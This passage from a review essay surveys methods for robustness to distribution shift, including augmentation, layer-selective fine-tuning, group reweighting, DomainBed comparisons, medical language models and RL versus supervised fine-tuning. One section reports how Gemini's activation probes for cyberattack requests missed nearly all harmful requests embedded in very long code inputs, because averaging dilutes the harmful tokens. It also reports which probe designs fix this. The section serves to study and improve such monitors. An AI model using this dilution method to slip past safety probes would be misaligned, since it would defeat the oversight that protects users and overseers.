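Preserving the habitat helped, but cruder versions still worked fairly well. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, the score rose from 30.2 with no augmentation to 34.7. Pasting bird calls into recordings from any region raised the score on that task from 27.8 to 33.7. More than half of the gain on each task therefore came from knowing which part of the input to vary, and didn't require the finer knowledge about habitats.

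On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness, while standard augmentations only moved models along the usual line between ID and OOD performance. The paper uses linear regression to explain why. Suppose that p features vary between cameras, and that the developer has unlimited photographs from D cameras, where D is smaller than p. Let E be the extra error, compared with the best linear model, of a model that ignores all p features. The expected extra error of ordinary training is then at least

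E(1 − D/p)

With 505 varying features and 50 cameras, this is 0.90E, even with unlimited photographs per camera. A data-efficient method reduces the number of photographs a model needs, but here the developer is short of cameras. If augmentation makes the model ignore 500 useless features and keep the five useful ones, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. If the model ignores all 505, the extra error is E regardless of the number of cameras.

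Augmentation helped less when the model was broadly pre-trained. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, which reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 without stain augmentation and 97.1% with it, so augmentation removed about a quarter of its errors. On iWildCam, augmentation raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5. On both tasks, CLIP without augmentation beat the smaller networks with it.

The amount of work differs between tasks. Varying stain colours takes little work once someone has identified the stain as the problem. Pasting animals requires an outline of each animal, and pasting bird calls requires someone to mark when each call occurs and at what pitch.

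### Choosing which layers to tune

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a trained model and uses a small labelled set from the new source to tune one block of layers, with the rest frozen. Data from the new source count as in-distribution once a model has adapted to them, so this method adapts a model after a shift and does not make it robust in advance.

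A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer we tune. Its score is v·φ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the output weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. If a faulty camera turns every image into its negative, x becomes −x, and replacing B with −B restores every score without changing v. If the images stay the same but somebody swaps the two labels, replacing v with −v corrects the scores without changing B. Tuning both layers could solve either problem, but with few examples it may also damage the layer that was already right.

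Lee and colleagues found this pattern in larger networks. Tuning the first block worked best for noisy or blurred images, and tuning the last layer for Waterbirds and for hair colour in CelebA. Tuning the middle blocks worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new members, such as different vegetables. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy over three runs on two natural shifts. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 5.5 points, for the last layer on FMoW.

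| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, new regions and years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer, the earliest | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

The embedding layer was the best choice for tissue slides, where colour and lighting change, but it hardly helped with satellite images, where the buildings themselves look different. A developer who copied the successful setting from one task to the other would lose most of the benefit.

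The differences were smaller with another optimiser, and the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as labelled data increased. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing layers automatically by comparing the size of each layer's gradient with the size of its weights. This worked better than tuning every layer, but no better than choosing layers by hand. A general-purpose procedure can therefore replace some of the designer's knowledge.

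The choice of layer mattered even more without labels. Lee and colleagues used a method that adjusts a model to each unlabelled test image, and kept the changes from one image to the next. On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when the method could change every layer, but rose to 49.0% when it could change only the first block.

### Giving rare groups more weight

In Waterbirds, the designer knows that the background is misleading and labels it in every training image. Those labels divide the images into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The simplest correction samples each image with a probability proportional to

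1 / (number of images in its group)

Each group then supplies a quarter of the training examples on average. Each example of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each example of a landbird on land. Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied, instead adjusts the group weights during training to reduce the loss of whichever group is performing worst.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tries to find the groups without labels. A network that relies on the water has to memorise the waterbirds on land, and memorised predictions should be more fragile. Kumar therefore blurs every training image and records whether the network's prediction changes. Within each class, the images whose predictions change form one group and the rest form another. A second round of training gives all four groups equal weight. The table shows test accuracy.

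| Training | Overall | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 99.7 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 93.6 |
| Detected groups | 88.9 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| True groups | 92.3 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 91.9 |

Without group labels, accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the improvement with true labels. Accuracy on the other rare group, landbirds on water, rose only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 with true labels. This may be because the blur test wrongly flagged many landbirds on land. It flagged about 70% of each rare group, but landbirds on land are so numerous that they made up about two-thirds of the flagged landbirds. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land.

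The experiment used one dataset and one training run, so the exact figures may not replicate. The method may also need more knowledge of the task than it seems to. Kumar chose a blur that removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, which suits a dataset where the misleading clue is a large background. If the clue were a thin chest tube in an X-ray, the same blur might erase it and change the wrong predictions.

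### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training often learns the right features but combines them badly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on normal images and on birds against plain grey.

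| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was removed. All these networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably helped, though the researchers report similar results on other datasets without pre-training.

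Suppose a network has one feature s for the bird's shape and one feature b for the background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land". If the last layer computes s + 2b, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. In a balanced set of images, b gives no information about the label, so a last layer trained on that set should give it a weight near zero. The score then depends almost entirely on s, so the network classifies the bird correctly.

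The developer first trains a network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and fits a logistic regression to the network's features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that this second step needs a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that images held back from the first step work much better than reused training images. The second step takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models.

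Retraining only the last layer cannot recover a feature that the layer never receives. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important features in earlier layers. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers before retraining the classifier.

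#### When there are no counterexamples

Reweighting is also impossible if a group has no training images. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead gives the model pairs of images that show the same bird on land and on water. Between ordinary training steps, an extra step reduces the difference between the model's internal representations of the two images. If the model still labels the two images differently in too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary steps until the labels match.

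They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training and 56.7% for the best alternative they list. They then had the model name the background and ignore the bird. Pairs that varied the bird raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 62.7% to 86.7%. In both tasks, bird and background fit the training labels equally well, as in the folder example, and training on the pairs leads the model to use the intended one.

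The method did less well on hair colour in CelebA, where Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change each person's gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but Group DRO, which uses group labels, reaches 88.9%. Edits that change gender often change the hairstyle too, so the pairs contain unwanted differences. Training also took about three times as much computation as usual, though a setting that added only half gave similar accuracy.

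### When inputs get longer

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a recent example of classifiers that failed on longer inputs. Its activation probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations a language model produces for each token, and they detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short inputs and tested them on very long ones, which they made by placing requests before, after or between large collections of computer code.

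The simplest probe averages a score over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −0.1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.41 and the probe raises an alarm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.10 and the probe misses the same request. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this problem, but a long harmless input is more likely to contain a high-scoring token by chance.

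| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe missed only 10% of short attacks, so a test on short inputs would not have revealed the problem. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest average fixed most of it. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

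The window design relies on the fact that one harmful passage is enough to make the whole input harmful. It would work badly on long film reviews, because a review can contain a very negative sentence and still be favourable overall. The right design therefore depends on the task, even when the kind of shift is the same.

Prompting a general language model to classify also worked, but cost more than 10,000 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, with 0.7% false alarms, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%.

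### The evidence from DomainBed

The best-known case against specialised methods is the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They trained 45,900 networks, and no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point in average accuracy. They attribute ordinary training's strong results to a larger network, strong standard augmentation and careful tuning.

Part of the problem was choosing the settings. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training source. On Colored MNIST, where colour is an unreliable clue to the digit, IRM got 70.2% and ordinary training got 58.5% when the researchers chose settings with data from the test source. When they used only data from the training sources, IRM got 51.8% and ordinary training got 52.0%. IRM could ignore the colour, but the researchers needed data from the test source to find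 the settings that made it do so.

The conclusion has mostly held up for images. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a newer result in which ordinary training with extra tuning beat all recent methods on DomainBed. Specialised algorithms did slightly better in a comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), where SAGM, the strongest method using the older ResNet-50 network, beat ordinary training by about two points. But ordinary training with a newer network, DeiT-S, reached the same average as SAGM.

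| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| SAGM, ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| Ordinary training, DeiT-S | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |

The newer network lost 5.2 points on Terra Incognita's wildlife camera images, while SAGM gained a little on all four datasets.

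*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. All of its comparisons used a frozen pre-trained network, and ordinary training reached only 62.2% on PACS in that setup. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% in 2020 by training the whole network. Freezing the network makes the comparison between algorithms cleaner, but the gain on PACS is much smaller than the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

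Results on medical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven specialised algorithms on chest X-rays from four sources and intensive-care records from four regions. None of the algorithms consistently beat ordinary training on the X-rays. Some did slightly better on the intensive-care records, but only after the researchers added a strong spurious correlation.

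The results are less one-sided for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains, but some methods did better than that in their results. MOOSA, which adds puzzle-like training tasks, had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons of models trained on several sources. It led by 1.0 point in sentiment analysis, 1.9 to 5.6 points in recognising actions, and 8.3 points in diagnosing faulty motors.

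Other methods were much less consistent. MBCD was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, beating ordinary training by 5.1 points, but it came last on the motors. Even MOOSA got only 78.2% on the motors, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on data from the test conditions. Dong and colleagues are right that the problem is far from solved, but some specialised algorithms now beat ordinary training.

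### Specialised algorithms and task-specific choices

Researchers designed IRM, SAGM and MOOSA for distribution shift, but engineers apply them in the same way whatever the task, so they are general-purpose methods, like larger models or prompts. The weak results of such algorithms on DomainBed therefore do not show that knowing the shift a task involves is useless.

DomainBed rules out some uses of that knowledge. One of its datasets, Rotated MNIST, contains digits at various angles. Adding rotated copies of the training digits would be an obvious solution, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz forbid it because it uses too much prior knowledge. This rule makes sense for comparing algorithms, but a developer who expects rotated digits has no reason to follow it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few.

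The difference was large on Camelyon17, where varying the stain colours beat the best alternative by 15.2 points. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues note that two specialised algorithms had done more than ten points worse on it than ordinary training. The causal argument from Veitch and colleagues and from Kaur and colleagues is a reason to expect results like these, since one fixed constraint cannot suit every relationship between a misleading feature and a label.

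This distinction should not excuse every failure. Gao and colleagues chose datasets whose shifts researchers already understood. Pathologists, for example, had long known that stains vary between laboratories. The results show how much correct knowledge helps, but give little evidence of how often a developer has it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that augmentation should help if the practitioner is "lucky" enough to cancel the right correlations. That may be a fair description when nobody has studied the shift.

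### The costs of knowing the shift

Most methods for handling spurious correlations need someone to label the misleading feature in at least part of the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Four of them need group labels, which are often too expensive to produce by hand. An automatic tool that groups images by the regions a model relies on performed poorly on complex features and very small groups.

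The most consistent method in the study, which Bender helped to develop, trains on edited images and needs no group labels. The small edited datasets of Cohen-Wang and colleagues are based on a similar idea.

Task-specific methods also need suitable validation data, which is a less obvious requirement. Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their validation sets, as a developer with only ID data would have to, and found that choosing settings became unreliable. Suppose a validation set contains ten waterbirds on land. If a model gets 80% of such images right in the long run, its measured accuracy on those ten will have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the highest worst-group score, the choice will depend largely on luck. Many published methods avoid this problem by tuning on validation sets with plenty of images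 from the rare groups. Even methods described as needing no group labels often use those labels for tuning.

#### Accuracy on ordinary images

Protecting a model against misleading clues can also make it perform worse when the clues are helpful. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from photographs that had misled GPT-4o. In one kind, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model says it is raining. The researchers generated ten more images of each kind, then fine-tuned two open vision-language models on some kinds and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters.

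| Fine-tuning data | Misleading photographs of new kinds | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real misleading photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The improvement on new kinds of misleading photograph is impressive because it suggests that a model can learn, in a fairly general way, not to rely on the obvious clue. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its correct answers. It may also have learned a new spurious pattern, since the most obvious answer was wrong in every generated image.

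Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading images are. If their share is p, fine-tuning on the generated images raises overall accuracy when

43.2p > 14.0(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 24%. With the mixed data, the threshold is about 19%. Misleading images are probably much rarer than that in normal use. Among the 55,911 questions that Yang and colleagues started from, reviewers attributed only 194 of GPT-4o's errors to spurious correlations, though GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed some. The fine-tuned model could still be preferable where a mistake on a misleading image is especially costly.

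Prompting required fewer resources and had smaller drawbacks. Telling Qwen to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on misleading photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%, and on ordinary images by about two points. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary images by about two points.

### A classifier and a new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find tumours in tissue slides and is about to replace its slide scanner. The staff expect the colours and sharpness of the images to change, but not the patients, the stains or the definition of a tumour. This should be a shift in the input, so reweighting groups would help little, and the earliest layers are the first ones to try tuning.

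The hospital can check this without paying for new labels. It takes 400 slides that pathologists have already labelled and rescans them on the new machine. It keeps 200 for tuning and 200 for testing, with no patient in both sets. If the classifier gets 94% of the test slides right on the old scans and 86% on the new ones, the new scans must account for the drop, because the slides are identical.

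The hospital should first try retraining on the old scans with random changes to colour and sharpness. If that raises accuracy on the new scans only to 91%, it can tune the earliest layer on the 200 new scans. On Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues reached 95.6% accuracy this way and 92.3% by tuning all layers, though their shift was between hospitals and not only between scanners. A difference of that size would be six or seven slides out of 200, too few to choose reliably between the two methods. The hospital should therefore choose the layer based on what it knows about the shift, and use the test slides to check whether the result is good enough.

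It should also label some slides from new patients after the change. If the tuned classifier gets 94% of the rescanned slides right but only 87% of the new patients' slides, something other than the scanner has probably changed, such as the staining or the mix of patients. Tuning the earliest layer further on the rescanned slides would be the wrong fix.

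## Broad general models against specialised ones

The hospital with the new scanner could avoid most of this work if it had a model already trained on slides from hundreds of hospitals and every common scanner. The new slides might then look much like ones in the training data. The strongest argument for general models is that, with broad enough training data, inputs that would be out-of-distribution for a narrow model become in-distribution. Fine-tuning the model for one hospital could even make it less robust, because it would concentrate the model on one kind of slide again.

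Suppose a model gets a share a of familiar inputs right and a share b of unfamiliar ones, and let c be the share of inputs in use that are familiar. Then

accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Suppose a general model gets 85% of its familiar inputs right and a specialised model gets 92% of its own right, while both get 50% of unfamiliar inputs right. If 95% of inputs are familiar to the general model, its overall accuracy is about 83%. The specialised model beats that only if more than 79% of inputs are familiar to it. It can therefore be clearly better on its own test data and still be the worse choice for a varied set of users.

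There is some evidence that coverage works this way. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models fine-tuned on more kinds of task do better on kinds left out of training, with roughly log-linear gains. Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further improvement of the same size needs far more data than the last. CLIP's results on sketches also fit this, since they depended heavily on drawings in its pre-training data.

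### Undisclosed training data

The coverage argument is hard to test because developers often don't disclose their training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call a training distribution "fully observable" if outsiders can get a representative sample of it, and "unobservable" if they can get none. The pre-training data of commercial language models are often unobservable or close to it.

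A general model that does well on a supposedly new test set may have extrapolated, or its training data may have contained the test questions. If it does badly, its defenders can always say that training didn't cover that kind of input. Researchers could test these explanations for CLIP by deleting images from an open dataset and retraining, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model.

Training also has several stages, and an input can be familiar from one stage but not another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format. The pre-training text may contain plenty of similar code, while the examples of instructions and answers used later in training contain nothing in that format. The model may then fail to follow the instruction even though it can write the code, and more pre-training on code would probably not be the right fix.

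### General and medical language models

Medicine has the most comparisons of general and specialised language models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 public medical benchmarks. Six were medical models, which developers had trained further on medical data. The table compares five of them with their general counterparts on the benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Each score is a win rate, a weighted average that the researchers used to rank all the models.

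| Medical model | General counterpart | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The MedGemma results are the clearest evidence that medical training helps. Baichuan-M2's gain may not come from medical data, because it writes out its reasoning and its counterpart doesn't. Another table in the paper gives AntAngelMed 0.489 against its counterpart's 0.487, a gain of only 0.002. Baichuan-M3 was slightly worse than its counterpart here but better on open-ended questions (0.568 to 0.516).

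Developers need to compare a specialised model with every available alternative, and newer general models often do better. Qwen3 30B, a later general model of similar size, narrowly beat the medical model Baichuan-M2 on the checkable benchmarks (0.559 to 0.552), though it lost on the open-ended ones. The top five models on the checkable benchmarks were all general. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with smaller models. Medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their bases, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the best average.

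These benchmarks are public, so any of the models may have trained on the questions. Newly written tests reduce this problem, and their results are mixed:

- *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced two tests of medical jargon. A medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both than its general counterpart, and was more overconfident about specialist terms.
- *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that medical models other than MedGemma did not beat general ones on questions about HIV care. It suggests that training on a narrow set of medical texts can cost a model the broad command of language that ambiguous cases require.
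- In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, medical experts compared an 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o at extracting clinical information. They preferred the medical model's factual accuracy in 35% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. The researchers were testing their own model.

The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that leading general models had improved at clinical reasoning but still had trouble extracting exact stretches of text. Systems trained for extraction have an advantage there, though it is shrinking.

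None of these comparisons measures robustness to a known shift. A medical model could outperform its base model on exam questions but do worse on notes from an unfamiliar hospital. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in everyday clinical practice.

### Supervised models built for one task

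In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (ICLR 2025), Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared pre-trained models with models trained only on the task at hand. The pre-trained models are specialised in a kind of data, such as DNA sequences, but broad within it, since developers pre-train them on huge collections and then fine-tune them for many tasks.

The models for genomics and satellite images started as standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the input. One automatic search chose the width of each filter and the spacing between the inputs it reads, and a second chose the training settings. The model for time series was a linear autoregression, a very old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. It could use up to 512 earlier values, whereas standard software often considers only about five.

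| Data | Measure | Best pre-trained model | Built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Time series, 28 tasks | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The task-specific models won clearly in genomics and came close in the other two areas. The autoregression had at most 513 parameters, while the pre-trained models had millions. Even with 20% of the labelled data, only one pre-trained model beat the supervised approach on satellite images, one on time series and two in genomics. This weakens the usual argument that pre-training is worthwhile because it reduces the need for labelled data.

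The study supports task-specific choices on ordinary accuracy, but not directly on robustness, because its main tests use standard benchmarks and don't examine distribution shift. It also gives some support to general-purpose procedures. The search repeatedly found similar networks for the same genomics task and different ones for different tasks, without a human expert in each task. Developers can therefore use the same method for every task and still fit a model to each one.

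The benefit of pre-training may depend on how similar the pre-training exercise is to the final task. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model pre-trained to fill in missing parts of prostate scans. After fine-tuning, it beat specialised models by 20.7% at correcting distorted scans and 15.9% at sharpening them, two tasks that also involve repairing images. Pre-training barely helped with grading suspected cancer, where the model scored 0.634, compared with 0.620 for the same network trained from scratch. The study covered only five tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

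*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language-based models can replace architectures built for particular kinds of data. The general models were competitive when labelled examples were extremely scarce, and on some symbolic tasks and knowledge graphs with text labels. This advantage in data efficiency is too narrow for them to replace specialised models altogether.

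### When the users change

A chatbot's users can change even if its task doesn't. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned each of three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately on 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. They tested these in 192 settings where the test prompts came from a later period, another group of users or another place.

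Each setting compared a model trained on the original data with the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the new prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table shows the results for the models trained on the original data.

| What changed | Settings | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
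| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, although the abstract calls it a large performance drop. If both models answered every prompt acceptably and GPT-4o rated one style slightly higher, the other model could still lose 88% of the time. For changes over time, the two models were fairly close.

The difference between the rows is surprising because, by one of the study's measures, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods. The study's design may partly explain this. In the time settings, the opponent's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models learned from overlapping periods, while in the other settings their data came from separate groups or places. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so the opponent may have trained on prompts almost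 identical to the test prompts. A useful control would compare two models trained on different random samples of the same users' prompts.

A larger base model did not reduce the loss rate. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters lost 45% of comparisons over time, 89% across user groups and 88% across places, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 44%, 88% and 88%. The extra size didn't make up for the missing data. But each model faced an opponent of its own size, so the larger model may well have given the new users better answers without losing less often, because its opponent improved too.

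Both sides can cite this study. Data from the new users helped, which favours fitting a model to its users. But the models that did worse had also been fitted to particular users, and a defender of broad coverage would say that this was why they did worse. Training one model on a broad mixture of users and comparing it with each specialised model would separate the two explanations.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

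If specialising a model narrows it, how developers do it may matter. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, for instance for a correct final number.

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. In their four task variants, supervised fine-tuning lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) performance by 8–80%, while RL raised it by 3–61%, according to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026). Later work in other fields often reports similar results. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RL after supervised fine-tuning improved results on DNA, RNA and protein tasks, with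 the largest gains on OOD data. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently did better than supervised fine-tuning in legal translation.

#### Why RL might narrow a model less

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities of picking each strategy on a new problem. Let S be the strategies with the most support from related training problems, and M the strategies that work on the new problem. After RL, the probability of picking a strategy that works is

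π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose the original model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and geometry 20%, and that algebra and search both worked throughout training. RL then drops geometry and keeps the other two in proportion, at 62.5% algebra and 37.5% search. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy rises from 50% to 62.5% on a new problem where only algebra works, but falls from 20% to zero where only geometry works.

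Supervised fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations. If every demonstration used search, the model would stop using algebra, even though algebra also solves the training problems. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore more likely than RL to narrow a model, but RL can do it too.

Results from real models are less clear-cut. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model the same way, and the two models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting than RL, though the Qwen model trained that way beat the RL versions on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

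#### When supervised fine-tuning catches up

Some of RL's advantage may come from unequal training conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at some tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise.

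Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for 20,000 solutions seen once. But weaker models improved less or got worse, and the training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data instead. Earlier comparisons often gave RL and supervised fine-tuning the same number of problems, but RL samples several answers to each one. In their main experiment, RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than RL with one correct answer per problem, about as well when the researchers matched the total number of answers at about 138,000, and better when those answers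 came from a mixture of two data sources.

More data helped here because it contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which is the coverage argument on a smaller scale. The result is also evidence against the "cat" argument, since a model that saw fewer examples was less robust.

The result supports supervised fine-tuning less than it first appears to. In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from the model that had already been through RL, so a developer would have to do the RL first. Several of the fine-tuned models also scored below 4% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. They probably failed to present their answers in the expected form, and part of RL's advantage may come from avoiding this problem.

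*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions. Current evidence suggests RL is the safer default when a developer can check answers automatically, but careful supervised fine-tuning can match it.

#### Longer reasoning

Training on longer reasoning can help with some unfamiliar tasks. When Ren and colleagues removed the long thinking passages from their mathematics solutions and kept only the final explanations, the Qwen model's score on GPQA fell from 63.3% to 48.3%, but its score on following instructions rose from 68.9% to 71.7%. In medicine, Warner and colleagues found that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer improved results on almost every benchmark, but the reasoning versions of the Ministral models did worse than the ordinary versions on almost all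 of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that written-out reasoning imitates patterns from training, and works only as far as new questions resemble the training data. The paper measures how far the two differ by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The argument could be true even where longer reasoning helps, because a strange problem may break down into familiar steps. If so, longer reasoning would fail when the steps are unfamiliar too.

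### Agents that gather information

Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed model, however broad, can handle some shifts, because earlier training cannot supply a drug guideline published yesterday or the contents of a private document. They propose instead an agent, a system built around a model that can take actions such as searching, running a calculation or asking a person.

They define the inputs that a model can handle as

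R = {x : some feasible setting of the weights gives an expected loss of at most ε on x}

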